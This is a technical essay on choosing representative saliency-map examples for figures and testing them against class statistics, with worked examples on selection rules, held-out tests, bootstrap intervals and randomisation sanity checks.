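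The same bins can supply examples for comparing methods. The researchers took one image from each of Grad-CAM's bins and showed the maps that two other methods, smoothed gradient times input and smoothed integrated gradients, gave for the same images. On VGG11, all three methods gave similar maps, even for images where Grad-CAM localised badly. For integrated gradients, at least, the similarity extended beyond these examples. Across the dataset, smoothing raised the rank correlation between its localisation scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.34 to 0.80.

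Their follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same trends in deeper networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152. It also evaluated layer-wise relevance propagation, which could localise better than all the other methods, but only with carefully chosen propagation rules.

AggAtt needs a standard layout because it averages by position. In the grids, the correct cell is always the top left, so relevance anywhere else in the average heatmap is visibly misplaced. Objects in ordinary photographs vary in position, so the average heatmap has no fixed correct region to compare against. An author can still sort the maps by the share of relevance inside the bounding box, divide them into the same bins and show the median example from each. But the author should either leave out the averages or align the objects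 first.

One drawback of the grids is that Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so their "typical" maps are typical of easy images. Another is that the localisation score doesn't measure where in the cell the relevance falls. If all the relevance for "horse" lay on a copyright tag in the horse photograph, the map would still get a perfect score and go into the best bin.

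### One image from each cluster

Another rule is to show one image from each cluster found by a method such as SpRAy, which groups maps by where their relevance lies. The Fisher model's horse maps fell into four clusters, two of which centred on the tag. This rule would therefore always have included the tag, whereas six random images might have missed it. But a reader who saw one image from each cluster would think that half of the horse photographs had a tag, unless the caption gave the cluster sizes.

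The author also has to say which member of a cluster to show. The clustering method *k-medoids* uses real data points as cluster centres, and the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that these centres can serve as representative examples. A central image shows what the members have in common but not how much they differ. Drawing two or three members at random gives some idea of the variation and may reveal that a cluster has no common theme.

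### Prototypes and criticisms

A set of typical examples leaves out whatever is unusual in the class. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that people also need to see what the typical examples fail to represent. Their method, MMD-critic, selects *prototypes*, which together resemble the whole dataset, and *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

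The method needs a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two items are. A common choice is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they become more different. For a class of $n$ items, the method looks for the set of prototypes $S$ that maximises

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

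The first term is high if the prototypes resemble many items in the class, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the squared maximum mean discrepancy (the "MMD" in the name) between the prototypes and the class. Because trying every set would take too long, the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that gives the highest $J$.

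To find criticisms, the algorithm computes a *witness function* for each remaining item,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

which is the item's average similarity to the class minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It then selects the set $C$ that maximises $\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)| + \log\det K_C$, where $K_C$ is the table of similarities within $C$. The last term keeps the criticisms diverse. For two items with a similarity of 0.8 it is $\log 0.36$, or about −1.02, while for two completely different items it is 0.

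Suppose a class has six saliency maps. The relevance lies on the horse in A, B and C, on a hurdle in D and E, and on a copyright tag in F. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and maps of different kinds have a similarity of 0. For one prototype, $J$ is −0.13 for A, B or C, −0.40 for D or E, and −0.67 for F, so the algorithm picks a horse map, say A. Adding B would give −0.03, adding F would give 0.10, and adding D or E would give 0.23, so the second prototype is a hurdle map, say D. The witness values of the remaining maps are 0.03 for B and C, −0.10 for E and 0.17 for F. If the author wants one criticism, the algorithm picks F because its witness value is the largest in magnitude.

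The value for E is negative because hurdle maps make up half of the prototypes but only a third of the class. The algorithm ignores the sign of $f$, so it can also select an item with a negative value as a criticism. A criticism is therefore not always a rare kind of map, and the selection doesn't show how common each kind is.

Greedy search can miss the best set. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* give conditions under which greedy search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the maximum of $J$. One condition limits the similarity between different items to about $1/n^3$ of an item's similarity to itself. For a class of $n = 100$ images, that is about one millionth, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a class with any groups of similar maps, though the search may still work well there.

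Kim and colleagues applied the method to photographs, not saliency maps. For ImageNet dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the criticisms for small pictures of aeroplanes showed planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes. Such a selection shows which photographs are typical of the class, but a typical photograph can have an unusual map. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves, the tagged ones didn't form a separate group. To choose representative maps, an author should therefore compute the kernel from the maps.

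There is little evidence that people benefit from criticisms. In a pilot study, participants assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups, such as kinds of fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random images, and 56% with all the images. But Jitkrittum points out that the study had only three or four participants. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), another selection rule did better than both MMD-critic and random sampling. Its prototypes were the images that a network still classified correctly after ten small steps designed to mislead it, and its criticisms were the images that the network misclassified after one such step.

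### The submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a selection rule together with LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. Their *submodular pick* looks for a small set of explanations that together cover the features that matter in many inputs. It puts the explanations in a table $W$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and gives each feature an importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$. The coverage of a set $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

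$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage most, until it has as many examples as the reader is willing to look at. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an input adds less coverage when the set already contains more inputs. This guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

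The following table contains five horse images, with a 1 where a feature matters to the classification.

| Image | Horse | Rider | Hurdle | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Image 2 covers three features with a total importance of 4.83, so the algorithm picks it first. Images 1, 3 and 4 would then add nothing, while image 5 would add an importance of 1, so the algorithm picks it second. The two images cover everything the classifier uses, but they aren't typical, because image 2 is the only one with three features and image 5 is the only one without a horse.

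The method is harder to apply to photographs than to text, because a word is the same feature in every document, while the third patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching patches by properties such as colour, but left this for later work. Named segments, like those in Hinns and Martens' tables, could serve as the columns. The author would also have to set a saliency threshold, because most explanation methods assign at least a little saliency to every segment. Without a threshold, a single image that contained every segment would cover everything, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the remaining images.

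The pick also requires explaining every image before choosing any. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, calls this a major challenge. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network with LIME. At that rate, 1,000 images would take about a week. Grad-CAM needs only one partial backward pass per image, so computing time hardly matters for that method.

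The researchers tested the rule, called submodular pick, on text by asking people to choose the better of two classifiers after reading explanations for a few documents. One classifier had higher accuracy on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower accuracy on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%). When the documents were chosen at random, 75% of people picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, and choosing the documents by submodular pick raised this share. In a simulated version of the task, the rule's advantage over random choice was largest when the user saw only a few examples. This suggests the rule could suit a small figure meant to expose faults, though the researchers did not test it on saliency maps in these experiments.

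### Matching the rule to the claim

The rules give quite different figures for the same class. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the saliency maps for "horse" highlight a copyright tag.

| Rule | Does a tagged image appear? | Can readers tell how common the tag is? |
|---|---|---|
| Six random images | In 74% of draws | Roughly |
| Three correct and three wrong predictions | In 64% of draws, in the earlier example | Roughly, if the caption gives the accuracy |
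| Best, median and worst | Yes, if the score penalises relevance outside the horse | Only that it affects less than half of the class |
| One image per cluster | Yes, if the tag forms a cluster | Only if the caption gives the cluster sizes |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Probably, if the kernel compares maps | No |
| Submodular pick | Yes, if the tag has a column and the set is large enough | No |

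An author needs a random draw to support a claim that most maps look a certain way, and criticisms, clusters or the lowest percentiles to support a claim to have looked for unusual behaviour. A figure can contain both, for example six random images in one row and three criticisms in another, with each row labelled. The author also has to choose the rules in advance, because running all six rules and printing the most flattering result is still cherry-picking.

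### From score distributions to single cases

A printed figure can show only a few images, but an interactive tool lets users move between the scores of a whole dataset and the cases behind them. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) describes such a tool for the text explanations a vision-language model writes to justify its answers to questions about images. The tool doesn't handle saliency maps, but they pose the same problem of finding representative and unusual cases among thousands.

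The researchers first interviewed nine people who develop or evaluate AI systems. One said they sample examples in practice instead of reading every one, and called this "not very satisfactory". Another wanted to see the distribution of the scores first and then examples from it.

ExCritique shows histograms of three quality scores beside a map of the dataset that places similar questions close together. One score measures whether the image supports the explanation's claims, another whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and the third whether the explanation mentions the relevant things in the image. Users can select a range on each histogram, open any case within those ranges and see how the software calculated its scores.

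Sixteen participants, most of them doctoral students, spent ten minutes looking for problems using ExCritique and ten minutes using a spreadsheet-like page. The page contained the same information, including the score distributions, but only let users sort the cases. Participants found an average of 2.44 potential problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the page. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), and nobody independently checked whether the problems were real. Participants opened about the same number of cases with both tools, and ExCritique didn't significantly increase their trust in the scores or make the work feel easier.

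On the page, several participants sorted a column and opened cases from the top, which makes cases in the middle of the distribution hard to reach. With ExCritique, participants combined filters, for instance to find explanations that scored high on one measure and low on another. One participant needed only two clicks for a task that had required tedious scrolling on the page. Others preferred the simpler page for studying a single case.

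Looking at single cases also led participants to question the scores. In an example from the paper, the model wrongly called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic, but its explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for mentioning the relevant things because it named both animals. An author who ranks saliency maps by a score could similarly check a few maps from each part of the score distribution before trusting the ranking.

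Such a tool makes it easier both to find faults and to cherry-pick examples. In the paper's demonstration, a user filters for wrong answers and a range of each score, then opens one of the 11 matching cases. If an author published only that case, readers couldn't tell how it had been found. Publishing the filter settings and the number of matches, along with all 11 cases or a random one, would let readers repeat the search.

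## Testing whether the examples and the statistics agree

Fixing the selection rule in advance prevents authors from picking only flattering images, but a pattern in a dozen example maps may still not hold for the rest of the class. Authors usually check this by computing an average heatmap or another class statistic and looking for the same pattern. The strength of a match as evidence depends on where the statistic comes from.

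### Errors that the examples and the average share

If an author computes the average heatmap with the same method as the maps in the figure, a match shows that the examples are typical of the method's output. It is only weak evidence that the method is faithful, because the examples and the average inherit the same errors. The score of pixel $p$ in the map of image $n$ can be written as

$$R_p^{(n)} = U_p^{(n)} + b_p + e_p^{(n)}$$

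where $U$ is the pixel's real importance to the model, $b$ is an error that the method makes in every image, and $e$ is an error that varies randomly between images. Averaging over 100 images shrinks the random error to about a tenth of its typical size but leaves $b$ unchanged. The average heatmap therefore looks smoother and more trustworthy than a single map while containing the same systematic error.

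*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identifies a possible source of such errors. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, so its heatmaps may not mark the places the network used. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of two cells in one feature map. The cells hold 4 and 1, and their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so they contribute 0.4 and 0.9 to the score. Grad-CAM replaces both weights with their mean, 0.5, and gives the cells values of 2 and 0.5, so it highlights the cell that contributed less. If this happens in most images of a class, the average heatmap will highlight the wrong place too.

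Maps can also be consistent across a class without being informative about it. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people five photographs of one bird species with their saliency maps and asked whether the maps focused on the same parts of the bird. Of nine methods, FullGrad got the highest mean rating, 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM the lowest, 3.22. In another experiment, people saw four maps of one animal photograph, each explaining a different class, and had to pick the map for the true class. They chose correctly most often with Grad-CAM, 43.9% of the time. With FullGrad they were right 23.7% of the time, no better than guessing, possibly because its maps look much the same whichever class they explain. The experiments used different photographs and networks, and each survey had only 20 to 25 responses, so the reversed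 ranking needs confirmation.

A match between the examples and the average is only weak evidence that the method is faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that they match 95% of the time if the method is faithful and 80% of the time if it isn't. If we start with a 50% probability that the method is faithful, a match raises it to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A test passed by 90% of faithful methods and 20% of unfaithful ones would raise it to 82%.

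About nine independent matches of the weaker kind would equal one pass on the better test. Matches in nine classes don't count as independent, because the same method produced all the maps and may have made the same error each time. The comparison is still worth making, mainly because a mismatch is more informative than a match. If the author can rule out a fault in the statistic, a mismatch would lower the probability from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

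### Claims that could turn out false

Suppose a classifier sorts wildlife camera photographs into 12 species, and most of the example saliency maps for "fox" highlight the tail. An author might write that the tail is fundamental to how the model recognises foxes. It is hard to think of a result that would contradict this claim, because "fundamental" is so vague.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve such a claim in steps, using the example of neurons that respond to a particular feature. The table applies their four levels to the foxes.

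| Level | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The tail is fundamental to recognising foxes | None |
| Weak | If the tail matters, some maps should highlight it | No map highlights it |
| Average | If the model needs the tail, it should miss more foxes whose tails are hidden | It detects both groups equally well |
| Strong | The loss should grow with the share of the tail hidden, and exceed the loss from hiding an equal area of the legs | Hiding the legs costs as much, as it would if the model used the fox's whole outline |

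The strong claim includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. Most figures with example maps support only the weak claim, since they show that some maps highlight the tail. A class statistic can support a more exact claim about how many maps do so and by how much, but this is still a claim about maps, while the average and strong claims are about the model's output.

Leavitt and Morcos also recommend showing where each example lies in the distribution of the quantity it illustrates. Readers who see in a caption that a fox map is at the 97th percentile for relevance on the tail will know it isn't typical.

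*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, tested against an explicit, meaningful alternative hypothesis. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper reports that explanation methods can likewise produce plausible results for networks with random weights.

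*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), sets three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning the same interpretation holds across runs and on inputs unlike the training data. It should also be predictive, meaning it leads to correct expectations about cases nobody has yet examined. The researchers rate four families of methods, mostly used on language models, by judgement rather than measurement. They find that none meets all three standards and that attention meets none of them.

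Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "man". To distinguish the two, the researcher needs sentences from outside the training data about female doctors or men in other jobs. The foxes present the same problem if one camera took all the fox photographs in the collection. A random split puts the same coincidence in both halves, so a claim can pass a held-out test and still be wrong about photographs from elsewhere.

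### Testing on held-out images

The author first splits the images into an exploration set and a held-out set. After looking at randomly drawn examples from the exploration set, the author writes down a prediction about a specific statistic and the result that would refute it. The author computes the statistic on the held-out images only after writing these down.

This split matters because a pattern chosen for being striking will usually look striking in the data it came from. Suppose an author divides an average heatmap into 20 regions and tests each for unusually high relevance at the 5% level. If no region is unusual and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An author who picks the brightest region and tests only that one has in effect run all 20 tests.

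When there are too few images to divide, researchers can use selective inference instead. This method calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as large, counting only datasets that would have led the researcher to choose the same region. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) derives such tests for the region a saliency map highlights, and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies the idea to networks that process graphs. The 2023 test compares the pixels in the highlighted region with those of a reference image, so a small p-value is evidence that the region differs from the reference, not that the model relied on it.

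The result should include an effect size and an interval, since with enough images even a negligible difference is statistically significant. The author can compute the interval with a bootstrap, which draws images with replacement from the held-out set to make a new set of the same size, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap has to draw whole images rather than individual pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a map are not independent. At 224 by 224 pixels, 150 maps contain about 7.5 million scores but are evidence about only 150 photographs.

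### An invented case

In the fox study, the relevance is concentrated on the tail in nine of 12 photographs drawn at random from the exploration part. The statistic is the tail's share of the positive relevance on the fox minus its share of the fox's area. If a tail covers 15% of the fox and holds 33% of the positive relevance, the statistic is 0.18.

The author predicts a mean excess above 0.10. The claim passes if the whole interval lies above 0.10, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is undecided otherwise. A threshold of zero would be too lenient because an excess of 0.01 would pass with enough photographs.

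In 150 held-out photographs, the mean excess is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.30. A bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.23, so the claim passes. But the author has made a similar claim for each of the 12 species. If the true excess were exactly 0.10 for all of them, the chance of at least one claim passing would be 26%. Dividing the 5% error rate by 12 (the Bonferroni correction) lowers that chance to about 2.5%. It also widens the fox interval to 0.11–0.25, but the fox claim still passes. The squirrel claim, with a mean of 0.16 and the same spread, would have passed without the correction but is undecided with it, because the corrected interval is 0.09 to 0.23.

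These intervals assume that the photographs are independent. Wildlife cameras often take bursts of photographs. If the 150 photographs were 30 bursts of five nearly identical frames, the uncorrected fox interval would be about 0.07 to 0.29, and the claim would be undecided. The bootstrap should then resample whole bursts. If the data are split in two, putting all the photographs from one camera in the same part also prevents the same fox from appearing in both.

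The result supports the claim that maps for foxes usually favour the tail. To learn whether the model uses the tail, the author needs evidence that doesn't come from the maps. The collection might contain 60 further photographs in which plants hide the tail and 60 in which they hide a similar area of the legs. If the classifier detects 42 of the foxes with hidden tails and 53 of those with hidden legs, the detection rate is 18 percentage points lower for hidden tails, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 32. If the method highlighted tails merely because they are bushy, its maps would agree with this result only by luck. The two groups could still differ in another way, for example if foxes with hidden tails tend to stand further away.

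### When the examples and the statistic disagree

Suppose instead that the mean excess in the held-out photographs is 0.03, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.07. The claim fails, although nine of the 12 examples seemed to support it. The author can look for the cause of the disagreement before discarding either the examples or the statistic.

The examples may be unrepresentative of the class. If only 30% of the class's maps concentrated relevance on the tail, a random draw of 12 would contain nine or more of them only about once in 600 draws, so the author should check whether the draw was random and whether the two parts of the data contain the same kinds of photographs. A new random draw from the held-out part would quickly show whether the original examples were unusual.

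The model may also use different strategies for different photographs in the class. A histogram would then show two peaks, for instance at 0.40 for 30% of the photographs and −0.13 for the other 70%. If the high values come from infrared photographs taken at night, where the pale tip of the tail stands out, the right claim may be that the model uses the tail at night.

An average heatmap may disagree with the examples only because the foxes face different ways, like the greyhounds that stood on either side of the picture. The author can check this by measuring the smallest area that holds half of the relevance. If this area is 4% of the image in a typical map but 30% in the average heatmap, the individual maps are concentrated in different places. If the direction the foxes face is the cause, mirroring the maps so that they all face the same way should sharpen the average.

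The statistic itself may be wrong. For example, a segmentation model might miss most tails in infrared photographs, so relevance on the tail would be counted as relevance on the body. The author can test for this by outlining a few tails by hand and making artificial maps with a known answer. A map with all its relevance on a tail that covers 15% of the fox should give an excess of 0.85, and a map that spreads relevance evenly over the fox should give zero. Other values indicate a fault in the masks or the code.

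A revised claim, such as the one about foxes at night, is based on the held-out photographs, so those photographs can no longer be used to test it. An author who expects to revise the claim should keep a third split of the data untouched. Otherwise, the author can try one explanation after another until the examples and the statistic agree.

### Doctors and nurses

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, includes an experiment with several kinds of evidence about the same claim. The researchers adapted VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, training it on the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%.

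Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers counted the people in the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training data, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on what they call a more balanced test set.

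The gender counts, the errors and the retraining don't depend on Grad-CAM being faithful, so they are better evidence than an average heatmap would have been. The counts show that a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 85% of the search results. The same rule would have been right for only half of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the test set was even roughly balanced, the network must also have used other features to reach 82% accuracy.

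The evidence that the network relied on gender is stronger than the evidence that it relied on faces and hair, because retraining on balanced data would also have helped if the network had recognised gender by clothing or build. A map that highlights a face also doesn't show which property of the face mattered, which could equally have been age, glasses or a surgical cap. Lee and colleagues' translation example has the same structure. The balanced training data helps here because it separates gender from profession.

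The researchers don't report the size of the test set or how many maps highlighted the face, and it is unclear whether both accuracies refer to the same test images. They also didn't train a control network with the same number of new images but the old gender balance, so part of the gain could have come from greater variety in the images.

The appendix compares the two networks' maps on three photographs. For a nurse whom both networks classified correctly, the relevance moved from the face to the short sleeves. For two female doctors whom only the new network classified correctly, it moved from the face and hair to the white coat and stethoscope. The researchers describe these as the right regions, but short sleeves may be another shortcut because some doctors wear them too. Three photographs also can't show how often the maps changed this way.

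*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) compared several measures of bias based on Grad-CAM maps with the difference in accuracy between men and women in a doctor and nurse dataset. It reports that measures based on imperfect maps can greatly overestimate the bias of an unbiased model. For example, if an unbiased model's maps highlighted the face by mistake in 10% of images, counting those maps would give a bias estimate of 10% instead of zero. Using more images would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

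### From five images to sixty-five

The doctor and nurse experiment examined one claim about one network. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) made over a thousand claims from small sets of examples and checked whether many of them held for further images. They wanted to know which visual features networks use to recognise ImageNet classes, and whether each feature is *core* (always part of the object) or *spurious* (merely tending to appear with it).

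The researchers used a ResNet-50 network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the neurons near the output of such networks often respond to features that people can name. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's mean activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most, maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the response. In one case the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image made clear that the neuron responded to the wires.

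Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority vote decided whether its feature was spurious. Across 232 classes, they labelled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images of each class that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class's training images. For each spurious feature, they showed workers the top five and bottom five of these images and asked whether the maps focused on the same thing. Most workers said they did for 152 of the 160 features (95%).

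This is a real test of typicality because it could have failed, but it covers a narrow range. The images at ranks 61 to 65 still activate the neuron more strongly than 95% of the images in the class, and the top five probably include many of the images that workers had seen when they chose the label. The result therefore supports using the label for the 65 images but not for a typical image of the class.

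The success rate was lower when the project grew to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that the labels held for 96.48% of 4,370 core features but only 86.83% of 630 spurious ones. Five striking images were thus a less reliable guide to shortcuts than to parts of the object, perhaps because backgrounds vary more between photographs.

Singla and Feizi also tested whether a second network, an ordinary ResNet-50, depended on the regions highlighted in the first network's maps. They added random noise to those regions and measured the ResNet-50's accuracy. For the class "drake", a male duck, it classified 95.4% of the unaltered images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most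 4.6. Because these drops occurred in a different network, an error peculiar to the first network's maps can't easily explain them.

Water often covers more of a photograph than a duck's head does, so it may have received more noise in total. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with noise of similar average strength for different features and found similar trends. They also report that in 34 of the 93 classes, the loss for some spurious feature was at least 20% higher than for some core feature. This result is less general than it sounds, because comparing the most harmful spurious feature with the least harmful core feature makes a large gap more likely. For the four ordinary networks they tested across classes, noise on core and spurious regions reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

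### Saliency and human judgements of generated images

Comparing a saliency statistic with judgements from people who never saw the maps also gives independent evidence. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) studied 40 pairings of an image generator with a dataset. For each, they trained a classifier to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. They computed maps with integrated gradients, took the median absolute score in each map, averaged these medians over the images, and rescaled the result to get a saliency value $s$. They then compared $s$ with the human error rate, the share of wrong answers people gave when asked whether an image was real.

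Many of the classifiers recognised only images from the generator they had been trained on. For these classifiers, $s$ tended to be higher when people found the generator's images harder to tell from real ones. The relationship was weaker for classifiers that also recognised images from other generators. Ristori and colleagues suggest that such classifiers rely less on flaws specific to one generator, so their saliency would be less informative about that generator.

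They then combined $s$ with the classifier's accuracy $a$ in a single score:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = a + a^{100}(1 - s)$$

The score correlated with human error on all four image datasets, with coefficients from −0.69 to −0.96. But much of this correlation may be due to accuracy alone. At an accuracy of 95%, $a^{100}$ is about 0.006, so the saliency term almost vanishes. At 99.5%, $a^{100}$ is about 0.61, so saliency noticeably affects the score only when a classifier is nearly perfect. The paper also doesn't describe using a separate group of generators to choose the form of the score, so it is unclear how well the formula would work for new generators.

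The choice of statistic determined whether some results were significant. On ImageNet, which had 11 generators, the correlation was significant with the median score of each map (−0.69) and with the sum (−0.60), but not with the mean (−0.58). The difference between the sum and the mean is negligible, but the threshold for significance with 11 points is about 0.60. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would make these two results look contradictory.

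The choice of explanation method mattered more. Two other gradient-based methods, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, also gave strong correlations with human error, but Grad-CAM and two related methods did not. On the larger images, the coarse maps from these three methods tended to highlight similar central regions whichever generator the classifier had learned to recognise. Grad-CAM's example maps and average heatmap would have agreed well, since both would have been bright in the middle. Only the comparison with human judgements showed that the maps contained little information about the generators.

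That comparison covers the strength of the saliency but not its position. People and classifiers may also respond to different flaws in the same image, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the maps mark the flaws the classifier used.

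## Checking that the agreement depends on the model

If an explanation method marks the middle of every image, its example maps will match its average heatmap whatever the model has learned. The maps may also look right, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. The held-out test in the fox study doesn't rule this out. An author can check whether a pattern depends on the model by repeating the analysis on a network that has learned nothing and on maps made without a network.

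### Maps made without a model

Suppose the object's bounding box covers the central quarter of every photograph in a class. A Gaussian blob in the middle of the image, with a standard deviation of a sixth of the image's width, has about 75% of its relevance inside the box and an outside-inside ratio of about 0.11. In the 2016 table of ratios for the PASCAL VOC classes, only the deep network's 0.09 for aeroplanes is lower. The comparison is rough because real boxes vary in size and position. But the blob uses neither a model nor the photographs, and because it is the same for every image, each example matches the average exactly.

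An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, gives more convincing pictures because its output follows the outline of each object. If edges are three times as dense inside the box as in a blurred background, half of the edge map's relevance falls in the box and the ratio is 0.33. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with the maps from common explanation methods for three photographs and found that some were strikingly similar. They warn of confirmation bias, since a reader who sees highlighted edges on the object may assume they explain the prediction.

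### Rerunning the figure and the statistic

An author can produce the figure and the statistic again under five other conditions, keeping the photographs, masks, colour limits and formula the same and changing only the source of the maps. The conditions are a network with random weights, a network trained on shuffled labels, an edge detector, a centred blob, and the real network with the wrong target class. For each condition, the author reports the mean difference from the real model over the $N$ photographs,

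$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s_n^{\text{real}} - s_n^{\text{control}}\big)$$

where $s_n$ is the statistic for photograph $n$. Shuffled labels require training a second network, which may be too expensive for a large model. The other four controls only require new maps.

The table gives invented results for the 150 held-out fox photographs. The statistic is again the tail's share of the positive relevance on the fox minus its share of the fox's area.

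| Source of the maps | Mean excess on the tail | Real model minus control | What a small difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network, class "fox" | 0.18 | | |
| Random weights, mean of five networks | 0.13 | 0.05 | The pattern comes from the photographs and the architecture |
| Shuffled training labels | 0.12 | 0.06 | The pattern doesn't depend on learning what a fox is |
| Edge detector | 0.14 | 0.04 | Tails have many edges |
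| Centred blob | −0.06 | 0.24 | Tails are often in the middle |
| Real network, class "owl" | 0.16 | 0.02 | The network's maps favour tails for any class |

The maps still favour the tail, but most of the excess would appear without a trained network. If the differences from the edge detector have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval for their mean is about 0.01 to 0.07. The learned part of the excess is therefore probably real but small, and a reader who saw only the 0.18 would overestimate it.

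A faithful method can also produce a small difference. If the network recognises foxes by their tails, and tails are full of edges, a faithful map and an edge map will look alike. The statistic then can't distinguish a good method from one that ignores the model, so the author needs other photographs or another test.

The statistic also has to be comparable between a trained and an untrained network. *LAYER* (2025), which explains a network for a kind of lower back pain, gave the network random weights, recomputed the saliency of each tissue layer, and took a significant drop in average magnitude as confirmation that the saliency came from learned weights. But a network with random weights may produce smaller scores everywhere, in which case the average would drop even if each layer kept its share. The excess on the tail avoids this problem because it is a difference between two shares.

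*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, randomised all the weights at once with five different seeds. It compared the trained model's maps with those of the random models and with the input, and it also compared the random models' maps with each other. The last comparison gives a useful reference point because it measures how similar two maps are when neither model has learned anything. The paper repeated the tests for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, so the results don't depend on the one hurricane it uses as an example.

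### Adebayo and colleagues' tests

The controls with random weights and shuffled labels come from Adebayo and colleagues, who used them to test explanation methods in general. They worked with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and with smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes. In *cascading randomisation*, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers one layer or block at a time, starting nearest the output, and computed new maps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a separate test, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact.

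The label test compared the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
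| Gradient | Maps change | Maps change |
| Grad-CAM | Maps change | Maps change and become more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Maps stay the same | Maps change but still mark most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object's outline remains but the signs change | The object's outline remains but the signs change |

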